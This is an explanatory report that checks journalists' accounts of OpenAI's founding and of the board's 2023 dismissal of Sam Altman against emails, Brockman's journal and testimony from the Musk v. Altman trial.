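The two readings are more compatible than they first appear. Isaac was talking mostly about 2015, and Axios about what followed from 2017 onwards. People can also sincerely fear a technology and want to control it for that reason. O'Brien (2026), in *Could anything but profit steer AI?* for the Associated Press, found that Musk and Altman agreed on one thing, that building advanced AI would take enormous amounts of money. Their emails can show when they came to believe this, but are less useful for separating public spirit from ambition in their motives.

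OpenAI described a proposed merger with Tesla in March 2024, when it first posted the founders' emails. Isaac was therefore wrong when he said in the PBS interview that people had not known about Musk's proposal to put OpenAI inside Tesla until it came out at the trial.

Reporters also disagreed about who had won in the eyes of the public. Isaac told PBS that the main result had been to damage the reputations of Altman and OpenAI, and that in this respect Musk "did kind of win". Axios judged that Altman came out in a stronger position, since he could have lost his job after a defeat. In Seetharaman's article, the analyst Dan Ives called the verdict a "huge win" for Altman, while the trial lawyer James Rubinowitz said damaging evidence about OpenAI's governance was now permanently on the public record. These opinions about the damage are not evidence that the accusations were true.

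### Claims to check against the record

Several statements in this coverage are specific enough for documents or testimony to support or contradict them.

| Claim | Who made it | What to check it against |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's public story was far from what its leaders were doing | Hao, in her 2020 profile and to Cadwalladr | The founders' emails and Brockman's journal |
| Murati more or less started the internal complaints and supplied material for the Sutskever memo | Earlier reports summarised by Field | Testimony from Murati, Sutskever and Toner |
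| Murati sent memos to Altman and the board shortly before the dismissal | *The New Yorker*, according to Gizmodo | Her memo of September 2022 and the directors' testimony |
| The Sutskever memo ran to 52 pages | Field; a digest of the *New Yorker* article gives about seventy pages for Sutskever's material, which may include other papers | The memo itself |
| OpenAI and Anthropic discussed a merger while Altman was out | Axios, which said the trial had confirmed earlier reports | Testimony from the directors who took part |
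| Altman held investments worth billions in companies that worked with OpenAI | Seetharaman | The financial exhibits |
| Altman was open with the board about those conflicts | Taylor, as reported by Seetharaman | Altman's disclosures and the testimony of earlier directors |

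## Do the founding documents match earlier accounts of how OpenAI began?

The founding documents largely match earlier accounts of the main events. The founders' emails confirm Semafor's report that Musk tried to take control of OpenAI, although Semafor got some dates and sums wrong. They also support Hao's view that rivalry with Google drove the company from the start. They leave unclear how Brockman and Sutskever came to prefer Altman as chief executive, an important episode in Hao's book.

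Most of these emails were public well before the trial. *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)* compiles online those released by December 2024, five months before Hao published *Empire of AI*. She could have used them, so a match between the emails and her book may not be independent confirmation. Semafor's story and Hao's 2020 profile were published before any of the emails were released, so a match with either is stronger confirmation. The compilation lacks Brockman's private notes, which were released in January 2026, and several emails and texts that reporters listed during the trial. Exhibit numbers below come from The Verge's *All the evidence revealed so far in Musk v. Altman* (2026).

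### Altman's proposal and Musk's wording

A *New York Times* account, reposted as World Trade Scanner's *Ego, Fear and Money*, traces OpenAI to a dinner at the Rosewood hotel in Menlo Park, California. Musk dined there with Altman and several researchers a few weeks after he and Google co-founder Larry Page stopped speaking in the summer of 2015. Fortune (2026) reported that Musk also began the story with Page when he testified, saying Page had called him a "specieist" for putting humans first.

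Altman had put the idea to Musk before that dinner. On 25 May 2015 he emailed to ask whether Y Combinator, the start-up incubator he ran, should begin "a Manhattan Project for AI". He thought nobody could stop humanity from developing AI, and that it would be good for "someone other than Google to do it first". Musk answered that it was probably worth a conversation.

On 24 June Altman sent Musk a five-part plan (Exhibit 5). A group of seven to ten people would start work in a spare Y Combinator building. A foundation would own the technology and use it "for the good of the world". Where the right use was unclear, five people would decide: Altman, Musk, Bill Gates, and the technology billionaires Pierre Omidyar and Dustin Moskovitz. Musk replied, "Agree on all." Altman proposed the lab, though the quarrel with Page may explain why Musk was receptive.

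The Verge's statement that Musk "largely drafted OpenAI's mission" is accurate for the opening of the launch announcement. On 8 December 2015, Musk sent Altman three paragraphs (Exhibit 14) describing a nonprofit "unencumbered by an obligation to generate financial returns". Altman returned them about an hour later with only the middle paragraph rewritten. OpenAI's published version of 11 December (Exhibit 17) kept that idea in slightly different words. But Brockman, Altman and Sutskever had been drafting the rest of the post since November, and Altman's June plan already included using AI for "individual empowerment".

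The Verge dates OpenAI's articles of incorporation (Exhibit 16) to 8 December 2015 and quotes a commitment to ensure that "artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity". That wording may come from a later restatement of the articles, since Musk and Altman both wrote "digital intelligence" in their drafts that day. It is therefore weak evidence of what the founders promised at the start.

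### How open the research would be

Hao's 2020 profile described how competition and the need for money had eroded OpenAI's ideals of openness. She later told Big Think that she had changed her mind and now thought the founders had an "egotistical motive" from the outset, because they disliked Google's dominance and wanted to dominate instead.

The founders never planned to publish everything. In June 2015, Altman proposed an ongoing discussion of which work to open-source (release for anyone to use). In October, he suggested that he and Musk start a safety board as a "second key" for releasing anything dangerous (Exhibit 7, missing from the 2024 compilation).

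Sutskever was more explicit on 2 January 2016, when he told his co-founders that it would make sense "to start being less open" as they got closer to building AI. He said the "Open" in the name meant that everyone should benefit from the results, and that it was "totally OK to not share the science", to which Musk replied "Yup". Demis Hassabis, who ran Google's DeepMind laboratory, had earlier written to Musk that praising open-source AI was "actually very dangerous". The 2024 release blacked out Hassabis's name, and the trial exhibit restored it (Exhibit 516).

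This was less than a month after the launch, so the founders already expected to become less open, and Hao's account of a gradual move away from openness is incomplete. Sutskever added that sharing everything was the right strategy for the short and possibly the medium term "for recruitment purposes", which supports Hao's broader argument that OpenAI's idealistic public image was also useful to it.

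They did disclose part of the plan, however. In March 2016 Brockman sent Musk his proposed answers to a *Wired* fact-checker. He planned to say that OpenAI thought it best to give away its research in the short term but might later hold back something dangerous. Musk approved. Two months later Brockman told him he intended to reassure Google's policy staff that OpenAI did not object to proprietary work and "may even generate revenue" itself one day (Exhibit 532).

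The rivalry with Google is plain throughout the emails. On launch day Altman warned that DeepMind was preparing large counteroffers to OpenAI's recruits, and he proposed raising everyone's pay by $100,000 to $200,000 a year. "Deepmind is causing me extreme mental stress," Musk wrote in February 2016. But these emails do not fully support Hao's claim that the founders wanted to dominate. Altman and Musk had both drafted language against concentrating the power of AI, and Musk feared DeepMind because he thought it wanted "one mind to rule the world". Musk's demands in 2017 are better evidence for Hao's claim.

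### Musk's terms for a for-profit company

By 2017 the founders had found that progress depended on buying far more computing power. On 12 July Sutskever told Musk that OpenAI needed to go from 600 specialised chips to 5,000 as soon as possible, and that the hardware for a human-level system should ultimately cost less than $10 billion. The next day Brockman texted Zilis that Musk thought the nonprofit had been the right choice early on but "may not be the right one now". On 21 July Brockman proposed adding a for-profit business from 2018 (Exhibit 631).

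OpenAI has argued that Musk doubted the nonprofit from the beginning. In a post opposing his lawsuit, OpenAI (2024) quoted his email of 20 November 2015, which said it was "probably better to have a standard C corp with a parallel nonprofit" (Exhibit 25). A C corp is an ordinary American company. But in another email that month, Musk suggested an "independent, pure play 501c3", a tax-exempt charity, whose surplus revenue would go into its cash reserves (Exhibit 12). That email was not in the 2024 releases, so Musk's lawyers could fairly object that OpenAI had quoted only one of his opinions. In December 2016, though, he wrote to colleagues at Neuralink, his brain-implant company, that choosing a nonprofit "might, in hindsight, have been the wrong move" (Exhibit 559).

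The negotiations of August and September 2017 were about who would own and control the new company. Brockman told Zilis on 4 September that Musk seemed "fairly non-negotiable" about having 50 to 60 percent of the equity. OpenAI first disclosed in March 2024 that Musk had demanded a majority stake, initial control of the board and the post of chief executive. A table of proposed shareholdings from September 2017, released during the trial, complicates that account. Musk's adviser Jared Birchall attributed the table to Sutskever and Brockman, and it gave Musk 51.20 percent and the other three founders 11.01 percent each (Exhibit 153). So at that stage, two of the people negotiating with Musk were prepared to let him own most of the company.

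They found control harder to accept. Sutskever suggested three board seats for Musk and one each for himself, Brockman and Altman, which would have left Musk one vote short of a majority. On 13 September Musk asked for four seats (Exhibit 686). He wrote that he would "unequivocally have initial control of the company, but this will change quickly", and described a later board of perhaps sixteen people on which he would have a quarter of the influence. In late August, Brockman and Sutskever had told Zilis that they wanted an "ironclad" guarantee that nobody would keep absolute control over advanced AI (Exhibit 152). When she passed this on, Musk told her to encourage them to start their own company.

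Later in August, Birchall told Musk that he had withheld the usual quarterly donation of $5 million, and Musk told him to keep doing so (Exhibit 662). In September, Musk texted Zilis and others that they should get going on the new company "as I promised Greg and Ilya" (Exhibit 691). The company was formed on 15 September as a public benefit corporation (Exhibit 693), the legal form OpenAI's business has today.

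Axios' *Musk casts himself as AI's good guy in testimony vs. OpenAI* (2026) summed up the company's view of these papers as showing that Musk was content with a for-profit OpenAI as long as he thought he could control it. Musk's lawyers argued in a court filing that he had insisted any new business support the nonprofit's mission and remain "essentially" philanthropic, a word they took from Brockman's notes of a September 2017 call.

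In reply, OpenAI's *The truth Elon left out* (2026) printed more of the notes. Musk had been asking how to turn the nonprofit into an "essentially philanthropic endeavor" that was also a "B-corp or C-corp". The filing left out "B-corp or C-corp", the phrase that hurt his case. But in the same call he said he would not shut down the nonprofit, which "should still exist in some form". The fuller notes make it very hard to argue that Musk opposed every for-profit company, but they do not show that he would have accepted the one OpenAI built later. Asked under cross-examination whether a cap on investors' profits would have satisfied him, he answered that it depended on how high the cap was, according to Fortune's *Elon Musk gets testy on the stand* (2026).

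### The "Honest Thoughts" email

On 20 September 2017, Sutskever sent Musk and Altman an email headed "Honest Thoughts", signed by himself and Brockman (Exhibit 158). They wrote that they had been close to a final commitment the day before, but had realised they were holding back serious concerns because they feared losing both men as partners.

They wrote to Musk that the proposed structure could leave him with "unilateral absolute control over the AGI". He had told them he did not want such control, but the negotiation had persuaded them that it was very important to him. For example, he insisted on being chief executive while saying that he hated the job. OpenAI existed partly to prevent an "AGI dictatorship", and they thought it foolish to build a company in which Musk could become the dictator. They still wanted to work with him so much that they offered to give up equity and make themselves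 easy to dismiss.

They also questioned Altman's motives. "We don't understand why the CEO title is so important to you," they wrote, adding that his stated reasons had changed. They asked whether advanced AI was truly his primary motivation and how it connected to his political goals. They said they had not been able to "fully trust" his judgements because they did not understand his "cost function", an engineer's term for what somebody is trying to achieve and what they would give up for it.

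The email shows that two of Altman's closest colleagues, one of them Sutskever, doubted his candour about his aims six years before the 2023 dismissal. They stopped short of accusing him of lying. They also told him that his answers had repeatedly proved "deep and correct", and credited him with standing up to Musk over long-term control when they had been ready to let the question go. The criticism that reporters quoted in 2026 was already known, since Transformer's *New OpenAI emails reveal a long history of mistrust* had highlighted it when the emails first appeared.

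Sutskever and Brockman also admitted that the prospect of financial return in two or three years had driven their decisions, and wrote, "we did not speak our full truth during the negotiation".

Musk answered nine minutes later that this was "the final straw" (Exhibit 157). He told them to either do something on their own or continue with OpenAI as a nonprofit, and said he would stop funding it until they made a firm commitment to stay. Otherwise, he wrote, he was a fool paying for them to create a start-up. His lawyers could present this as a demand to keep the charity. OpenAI treats it as what he said after losing the argument over control. Both descriptions fit the email, because Musk offered the nonprofit option only after his own for-profit plan had failed. Altman wrote the next morning that he remained enthusiastic about the nonprofit structure.

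### Brockman's private notes

On 22 September Zilis reported to Musk that Brockman and Sutskever wanted to continue with the nonprofit. She wrote that they knew they would have to guarantee they would not go off and do something else (Exhibit 159). But on 6 November 2017 Brockman wrote in his notes, "conclusion is we truly want the b-corp", using the founders' term for a public benefit corporation.

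These notes were the most important new evidence about the founding. *Greg Brockman's diary takes centre stage in Musk vs OpenAI* (TechCentral, 2026), an agency report published just before the trial, suggested that the case might depend on a few pages of them. Musk's lawyers quoted short passages to show that Brockman had hidden his plans. OpenAI published longer passages in January, but it too left out part of the entry.

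Brockman wrote, "Cannot say that we are committed to the non-profit," because if they were running a B-corp three months later "then it was a lie". Musk's side took this as worry about concealment. The surrounding lines better support OpenAI's explanation, that Brockman was working out what he could truthfully tell Musk and decided against a promise he might break.

OpenAI's explanation fits less well with the line in which Brockman expected Musk to say, "correctly", that the others had not been honest with him. Brockman meant that they had not been honest about still wanting a for-profit company without Musk. Shortly before, he had written that "the true answer is that we want him out". OpenAI maintains that Musk and his staff knew about the preference for a B-corp. But the company did not make that statement under oath, and the word "correctly" is hard to explain if Brockman believed Musk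 already knew everything.

In the best-known passage, Brockman wrote that it would be "wrong to steal the non-profit from him" by converting it without Musk, and that doing so would be "pretty morally bankrupt". The founders had not taken that step when he wrote this. Musk argued that they later did. OpenAI answered that he had resigned first and encouraged them to raise the money in their own way. The note proves that Brockman saw the moral problem in 2017, but it cannot show whether the 2019 deal was the theft he had in mind.

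Brockman had to explain his journal entries to the jury on 4 and 5 May. He testified that he had never committed to Musk to keep OpenAI a nonprofit (Yuan, 2026, *Personal diary of OpenAI's Brockman revealed to US jury in Musk lawsuit*). He called the journal, which he had kept since 2010, a stream of thought whose entries sometimes contradicted each other (The Verge, *We are now discussing Brockman's journal*). He said it was "very painful" to hear the entries in court, but that he was not ashamed of them.

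The November notes are consistent with much of that. In them Brockman wrote that he and Sutskever preferred the nonprofit to joining Tesla, and he ranked a well-controlled B-corp first, a well-funded nonprofit second and quitting third. No document released by 1 May shows him giving Musk a guarantee. But less than three months later, on 31 January 2018, he emailed Musk that OpenAI should "try our best to remain a non-profit" to keep the moral high ground, and mentioned a "very large appetite for investments" among the people he was talking to. He avoided making a promise and did not say which structure he most wanted.

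Musk's lawyers also used the journal to argue that Brockman was after money. Miami Herald's *Musk's lawyer pushes OpenAI's Brockman to give back $29 billion* quoted a 2017 line that came up in the questioning: "Financially, what will take me to $1B?" By the trial, Brockman valued his stake at almost $30 billion. He testified that compensation was "certainly secondary to the mission", according to NBC News reporting cited in The Slop's *$30 billion and counting*. Molo asked him several times whether his conduct made him "morally bankrupt", and Brockman said he did not think so, according to *Greg Brockman Defends $30B OpenAI Stake*.

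Brockman's private question in his diary about becoming a billionaire does not prove that he put money first. The "Honest Thoughts" email is stronger evidence, because in it he and Sutskever told the other founders that financial return had been driving their decisions. They called that attitude wrong, which also supports his claim that he cared about the mission. But the email is hard to reconcile with testimony that money always came second.

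### The Tesla proposal and Semafor's story

Musk's last plan was to fund OpenAI through Tesla. Andrej Karpathy, a founding OpenAI researcher whom Musk had hired for Tesla in June 2017, wrote to him on 31 January 2018 that OpenAI was "burning cash" and could not compete with Google. He thought the most promising option was to attach OpenAI to Tesla "as its cash cow". OpenAI's research would help Tesla finish a self-driving system, and the extra car and truck sales would pay for AI work on Google's scale. Musk forwarded the email to Sutskever and Brockman in the early hours of 1 February (Exhibit 749). He wrote that Karpathy was "exactly right" and that even with Tesla the chance of matching Google was small, but not zero.

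Semafor missed the Tesla proposal in its 2023 account, which relied on eight people familiar with the events. OpenAI disclosed it a year later. The emails and payment records nevertheless make it possible to check most of what Semafor reported:

| What Semafor reported | Document | Result |
|---|---|---|
| In early 2018 Musk told Altman that OpenAI had fallen fatally behind Google | Email of 31 January 2018: "on a path of certain failure relative to Google" (Exhibit 749) | Supported |
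| He then proposed to take control and run it himself | Texts and emails of August and September 2017 (Exhibits 152 and 686) | Supported, but the date is several months late |
| Altman and the other founders refused | "Honest Thoughts", 20 September 2017 (Exhibit 158) | Supported, though Brockman and Sutskever wrote the objections |
| He had already given $100 million | List of his contributions, May 2016 to September 2020 (Exhibit 112) | Contradicted: he gave about $38 million |
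| His payments stopped after he left | Email of August 2017 (Exhibit 662) and payment records to 2020 (Exhibit 91) | Contradicted: he suspended the large donations before leaving and made smaller monthly payments afterwards |

The first three rows are strong corroboration because Musk described his own demands in writing. Semafor merged two episodes, the autumn struggle over control and the winter Tesla proposal, which is an easy mistake for people recalling events five years later. The wrong donation total may have come from Musk, who had posted nine days before the story that he had donated about $100 million (Exhibit 1025). Hao came closer, giving $45 million according to Wink's notes on her book.

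Semafor also reported that staff doubted the official reason for Musk's departure in February 2018, a conflict of interest with Tesla. Texts released at the trial show that the conflict was real. Musk told Zilis that month that he would "actively try to move three or four people" from OpenAI to Tesla (Exhibit 761). But he also had a reason that the public announcement left out. In November he wrote to Gabe Newell, a co-founder of the video-game company Valve, that he had "lost confidence" in OpenAI's ability to find the resources to challenge Google (Exhibit 844).

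### How Altman became the preferred leader

Hao's book describes a contest between Musk and Altman to become chief executive. According to Blinkist's *Empire of AI Book Summary*, Altman appealed directly to key leaders and argued that Musk was too "erratic" to be in charge. Brockman and Sutskever chose Altman, according to Wink's summary.

"Honest Thoughts" confirms that both Musk and Altman wanted the title and that Brockman and Sutskever had to choose between them. It does not confirm that Altman won them over by attacking Musk's temperament. They objected to Musk having absolute power, which would have worried them even if he had been steadier, and they were openly suspicious of Altman's ambition. Two days later, Zilis wrote that Altman had lost a lot of trust in Brockman and Sutskever and planned to step away for ten days (Exhibit 159). If they had already chosen him as leader, the arrangement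 was close to collapse. Altman could still have made his case against Musk in conversation, leaving no email.

Brockman's November notes give a different view of how the three came back together. He recorded Altman saying that his views on structure were weak and "pale in comparison to making you guys fully happy". According to the notes, Altman was willing to work out the B-corp if the other two were unhappy with a nonprofit, and he preferred to keep Musk involved. This fits Hao's portrait of Altman as a skilled persuader, although in this case he persuaded the other two by deferring to them.

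The trial also revealed that Brockman had initially received a $10 million stake in Altman's family office as pay for working at OpenAI, according to *Greg Brockman Defends $30B OpenAI Stake*. Brockman testified that Musk did not know about the stake at first, and that he and Altman told Musk in 2017 when Musk asked. The stake gave Brockman a reason to favour Altman, although he still signed the email that questioned Altman's motives.

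A book extract published by Big Think places the decision within a year of Musk's departure, when Altman gave up the presidency of Y Combinator to run OpenAI. No exhibit released by 1 May records the decision, so Hao's account of the persuasion still depends on the people she interviewed.

### What the founders told Musk and the public after he left

Musk continued to receive details of the for-profit plan. On 25 March 2018 Zilis told him that Altman was designing an investment for four or five large companies, with returns capped at 50 times what they put in. On 31 August Altman sent him the terms (Exhibit 827). They included a warning that investors should think of their money "in the spirit of a donation", and a statement that the nonprofit's directors owed their duties only to the nonprofit. Birchall called the plan a "pretty plain vanilla for-profit structure" that would be hard to reconcile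 with a noble cause (Exhibit 828).

OpenAI sees these papers as proof that Musk knew what was coming and let it happen. In December 2018 he told the founders that they needed "billions per year immediately or forget it" (Exhibit 853). Fortune's *OpenAI emails show Elon Musk backed plans to become for-profit business* (2024) had quoted that line two years before the trial. According to OpenAI, when Altman sent Musk the draft announcement in March 2019 (Exhibit 239), Musk asked only that it make clear he had no financial interest in the new company. Musk can argue that the same terms put the mission ahead of profit. PBS's *Elon Musk tells his side of OpenAI's beginnings in trial* reported his testimony that he became worried only by late 2022 that Altman was trying to "steal the charity". Birchall's reaction strongly suggests that someone on Musk's side saw the risk in 2018.

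The public knew much less than Musk did. OpenAI published its charter on 9 April 2018 (Exhibit 24), two weeks after Zilis described the capped investment, but did not announce the for-profit arm until March 2019. A company may reasonably keep quiet about a deal it is still negotiating. When OpenAI explained Musk's departure, however, it cited his work at Tesla and left out the fight over who would control the company. That omission is better evidence than the silence about the deal for Hao's 2020 finding that OpenAI behaved differently in private from how it presented itself.

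## Does the testimony support earlier accounts of why the board dismissed Altman?

The testimony mostly supports previous accounts of the dismissal, though it supports the later ones better than the first. Sutskever, Murati, Toner and McCauley all testified that Altman had misled them or other people at OpenAI. In the testimony that reporters quoted, none of them said the board acted because of a dispute over how fast to launch products.

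### What reporters had said about the causes

Hao and Warzel gave the first explanation two days after OpenAI announced the dismissal, tracing the crisis to the split between staff who wanted to launch products and staff who feared the technology. In her book eighteen months later, Hao also criticised Altman's honesty.

Reporting by *The New York Times* shifted the focus from policy to management. The newspaper found that Murati had taken concerns about Altman's leadership to the board (Isaac, 2024), and it also reported on a private memo she had written to him.

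Hagey's 2025 account added Sutskever's files and a specific charge about safety approvals. According to *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*, Altman told directors in the winter of 2022 that a joint safety committee with Microsoft had approved three "somewhat controversial" enhancements to GPT-4. Toner later learned that the committee had approved only one. Directors were also surprised to find that Altman owned the OpenAI Startup Fund.

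By April 2026, when Farrow and Marantz wrote about Sutskever's papers in *The New Yorker*, the main question about the dismissal was whether the directors could believe Altman.

### The Sutskever memo

In his deposition of 1 October 2025, Sutskever explained how he came to write the memo. He had been talking about Altman with the three independent directors, who did not work for OpenAI: Toner, McCauley and Adam D'Angelo, the chief executive of the question-and-answer site Quora. One of them, most likely D'Angelo, asked whether he had screenshots. Sutskever then put together the memo, which was 52 pages long.

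On the first page, Sutskever accused Altman of a "consistent pattern of lying", of undermining his executives and of "pitting his execs against one another". Later pages covered particular episodes, at least one of which was about indecision rather than lying. Dario Amodei had wanted to run all of OpenAI's research and have Brockman fired, and Sutskever faulted Altman for neither accepting nor rejecting the demand. He thought Altman should have refused outright.

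Another episode involved Jakub Pachocki, a senior researcher who later succeeded Sutskever as chief scientist. Sutskever testified that Altman had told the two of them conflicting things about how the company would be run. This is better evidence than much of the memo because Sutskever knew it at first hand. When OpenAI's lawyer Sarah Eddy asked whether he had considered it lying, his own lawyer objected and he did not answer.

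Sutskever thought the directors should dismiss Altman. He sent the memo only to the three independent directors, using a form of disappearing email because he worried that it would leak. He said he didn't send it to Altman because, if Altman had learned of the discussions, he would "find a way to make them disappear".

These answers closely match what Hagey had published six months before the deposition, so she could not have copied them from it. She had described PDF files sent to Toner in self-deleting Gmail messages. Eddy also read Sutskever two sentences from Hagey's extract. Sutskever agreed with one, that he had been waiting for the board to change before Altman could be replaced, and explained that he needed a majority "not obviously friendly with Sam". Several directors had to leave before that was possible. He corrected the other sentence, which said he had expected employees to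 cheer the dismissal, saying he had expected them not to feel strongly either way.

Sutskever said he had never spoken to Hagey, so someone else had given her a largely accurate account of his thinking. Jurors probably never heard this exchange, because Gonzalez Rogers excluded both the article and the deposition passages that quoted it.

A digest of the *New Yorker* article puts Sutskever's material at about seventy pages, which is longer than the memo. The difference is probably due to a second, similar memo about Brockman, which Sutskever testified he also sent to the board. His lawyers had a copy, but Musk's lawyers did not and complained about it at the end of the deposition. Sutskever did not say how long the Brockman memo was, so it may not account for the whole difference.

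Murati supplied most or all of the screenshots in Sutskever's memo about Altman. They included texts between Altman and Brockman and part of her written review of Altman. Sutskever thought he had probably shown her the finished memo. He did not speak to most of the other people it named, so some of its claims are second-hand. His memo and her testimony are not independent sources for any episode he learned of from her.

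Sutskever repeated the main points in court on 11 May. The Star's *Ex-OpenAI exec Sutskever says he spent a year gathering proof* (2026) reported that he had discussed removing Altman with Murati "for a long time". He also told the court that Altman's behaviour was "not conducive to any grand goal", including building safe AGI. The headline goes further than his deposition, where he said he had considered the removal for at least a year, but that "planning" was the wrong word because it had not been feasible. He said he collected the screenshots after the directors asked for them.

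Sutskever had mixed incentives as a witness. He runs a competing laboratory, Safe Superintelligence, but he also stood to lose money if his evidence damaged OpenAI. He testified that he still had a financial interest in OpenAI, that its value had risen since he left, and that the company was probably paying his legal fees.

### Murati and the *New York Times* report

The record largely confirms the *Times* story that Murati disputed in 2024. Her private memo to Altman exists, though its date, 30 September 2022, is earlier than readers might have supposed. In it she wrote that "constant panic around our projects, people, goals" was producing "chaos and churn", and complained that pressure from above kept changing the company's priorities. She also asked Altman to bring his concerns about her work to her directly, because "I don't want to find out from others".

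In another passage Field quoted, Murati wrote that the company's most-cited goal was $100 million in revenue and that, in Altman's view, "it didn't matter how we got to this number". Much of the document is practical. She proposed that he use official channels to suggest changes and come to her for in-depth reviews when he was unsure how a project was going. In the passages Field published, she criticised his management but did not accuse him of lying.

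Murati went further in her deposition. When lawyers asked whether, by the autumn of 2023, she had found Altman candid with her, she replied, "Not always," according to Harrison Dupré. She agreed that he had undermined her and set executives against one another. Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos,' distrust* (2026) quoted her main concern, that he would say one thing to one person and "completely the opposite" to another.

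Those answers are hard to reconcile with the "strong partnership" she described to colleagues in March 2024. She worked for Altman then, which gave her a reason to be generous. By the time she testified, she was running a competitor, Thinking Machines Lab, and had a reason to be harsh. The 2022 document is useful because she wrote it before the dismissal and before she had her own company. It supports her testimony about disorder and about Altman going around her, but it helps much less in judging whether he was honest.

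Toner gave the best evidence that Murati took her complaints to the board. She testified that Murati's conversations with the directors had been "a significant factor" in their decision. Toner took part in those conversations, so her testimony is first-hand support for the central claim of the *Times* story. But Murati was not asking the board to remove Altman. Khaleej Times reported that she wanted him to remain chief executive and pressed the directors for a fuller justification.

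Bloomberg's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk* (2026) probably made a mistake in reporting that Murati recalled Musk "creating chaos" among executives. Khaleej Times reported that she used those words about Altman. That version fits the 2022 document, and Murati joined OpenAI only after Musk had left its board.

### The safety review of GPT-4 Turbo

The most specific allegation of dishonesty in Murati's testimony is that Altman wrongly told her OpenAI's lawyers had excused a new model from review by the deployment safety board. When a lawyer asked whether, as she understood it, Altman had been telling the truth, she answered "No."

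Peters (2026), in *Mira Murati tells the court that she couldn't trust Sam Altman's words*, reported that Murati then went to Jason Kwon, who had joined OpenAI as general counsel in 2021 and is now its chief strategy officer. She testified that what Kwon was saying and what Altman was saying "were not the same thing", which she called a "misalignment". To be safe, she made sure the model went through the safety board.

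The model was GPT-4 Turbo, a faster and cheaper version of GPT-4 that OpenAI announced in November 2023. *Ex-OpenAI CTO Mira Murati Testifies About Sam Altman Allegedly Lying to Her* took the model's name from *The New Yorker*. GPT-4 Turbo also came up in Sutskever's deposition, when Eddy questioned him about a section of his memo headed "Lying to Mira About Jason's Opinion About the DSB" (deployment safety board).

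Hagey's newspaper extract of March 2025 described Altman's message to Murati and the top lawyer's denial before *The New Yorker* did in April 2026. The allegation had also appeared in Sutskever's 2023 memo, and it came up in court in May 2026. These repeated accounts do not show that several people had confirmed it. Sutskever knew the story because Murati had told him. He testified that all the screenshots in that section of the memo came from her and that he had never spoken to Kwon about the matter.

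Her testimony still adds something because she described under oath her own conversations with Altman and Kwon. The screenshots are records from the time, so her account does not depend only on what she remembered two years later. But she gave Kwon's side as she had understood it, and sworn testimony from Kwon would be stronger evidence of what the legal department had advised.

Altman could have innocently misunderstood Kwon's advice or heard something different from another lawyer. Murati's word "misalignment" could describe either a misunderstanding or a lie, though her flat "No" leaves little doubt about what she believed.

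Musk's lawyer, Molo, made the episode sound worse than Murati had. He asked the law professor David Schizer to assume that Altman had released GPT-4 Turbo without a safety review and had falsely told others that it needed none. Schizer answered that a board could not accept such conduct even if the model turned out to be safe, Local News Matters reported. Molo's assumption is not evidence, and Murati's testimony contradicts the part about Altman releasing the model without a review. Sutskever said he did not know whether the model had gone through the safety board. He had once thought he knew whether Altman supported or opposed the review, he said, but had since realised that he did not know.

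When asked in general terms about Murati's assessment of his honesty, Altman said he disagreed with it. In his reported answers, he did not explain why he and Kwon had given her different accounts.

This episode is also separate from the one about the three GPT-4 enhancements, in which Altman reportedly misinformed the board itself and Toner found out. Murati's evidence about GPT-4 Turbo makes Hagey's report of the earlier incident somewhat more plausible but does not confirm it.

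### Toner, McCauley and the "pattern of behavior"

Toner told the court that the directors had no single reason for dismissing Altman. *Sam Altman defends himself as a ‘honest and trustworthy businessperson’* (Ortutay and O'Brien, 2026) quotes her as saying the directors had used the phrase "a pattern of behavior", which covered Altman's honesty and candour and his resistance to the board's oversight. She said the starting point was Sutskever's decision to confide his concerns.

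One entry in the live coverage by Robertson and colleagues gave Altman's lack of candour about the startup fund as the primary reason for his dismissal, but Toner's own words do not support that ranking. She had told much the same story in a podcast two years before the trial. Fortune (2024) reported that she complained Altman always had an "innocuous-sounding explanation" for each incident, and said that all four directors who dismissed him had stopped believing him.

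McCauley gave similar evidence. She said the board had "buckets of concerns", including resistance to oversight, lies and the worries of OpenAI's senior leaders. According to Local News Matters, she spoke of "repeated crisis events" that stemmed from Altman's behaviour. She added, "We had real doubts that we could trust what the CEO was telling us."

McCauley's most quoted charge was that other people at the company were copying Altman, and that this had produced "a culture of lying and a culture of deceit". *OpenAI CEO Altman Fueled 'Toxic Culture Of Lying,' Jury Told* (Atkins, 2026) took its headline from this part of her testimony. But McCauley was an outside director who did not work in the office, and Local News Matters reported that the board was "hearing about" the toxic culture. She could testify directly about what Altman told the board, but when she described how employees treated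 one another, she was mostly passing on what they had said.

ChatGPT's launch in November 2022 is the best-supported example of the board being left out. Toner testified that she learned of it from screenshots on Twitter. Daily Journal reported that she had been "used to the board not being ... informed about things". She concluded that Altman was not motivated to help the directors oversee him. Zilis, also a director at the time, said all the directors had "voiced extreme concern" about the lack of communication. Robertson and colleagues report that this was the first concern about Altman that Zilis raised internally.

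Zilis was not a neutral witness because of her ties to Musk, but Toner had no such ties and gave the same account. Not telling the board about the ChatGPT launch may have seemed less serious at the time than it did a year later. OpenAI launched ChatGPT as a research preview, using a type of model it already sold to developers, and did not expect it to become one of the fastest-growing products in history. That could explain why Altman did not think to tell the directors about the launch, but not why it was normal for them to be uninformed, as Toner testified.

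### The dispute over Toner's paper

In October 2023 Toner and colleagues published a paper that compared Anthropic's approach to safety favourably with OpenAI's. She said in 2024 that Altman was angry and began lying to other directors to get her off the board. Trial coverage by Robertson and colleagues gave details of this accusation. Altman allegedly told Sutskever that another director thought Toner should resign, but that director said she had never said so.

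Sutskever's deposition indicates that Altman was not alone in wanting to remove Toner. Sutskever had discussed with Altman whether to ask her to leave, and at one point he supported it. He remembered that the paper had praised Anthropic, and said it was "not far from obviously inappropriate" for an OpenAI director to publish it. A chief executive could reasonably object when one of his directors publicly preferred a competitor.

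That leaves the narrower charge that Altman invented a colleague's opinion to win support. Sutskever supposedly heard him do it, but when Eddy asked what the two men had said about Toner leaving, Sutskever could not remember the specifics. That colleague, another director, could reliably say what her own opinion had been, but she was not part of the conversation.

Altman has acknowledged some fault without admitting to a lie. In March 2024 he apologised for how he had dealt with a former director who he believed was harming OpenAI, and said he should have shown "more grace and care". He did not name her, but the description fits Toner.

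### How the directors tested the complaints

The directors did little before voting to check what Sutskever and Murati had told them. Toner said under questioning that neither Altman nor Brockman had been able to give his side, and that the board had not looked at either man's personnel file. Sutskever called the process "rushed" and blamed the board's inexperience. Murati, whose complaints had helped start the process, said the directors "had not followed a process that could be trusted".

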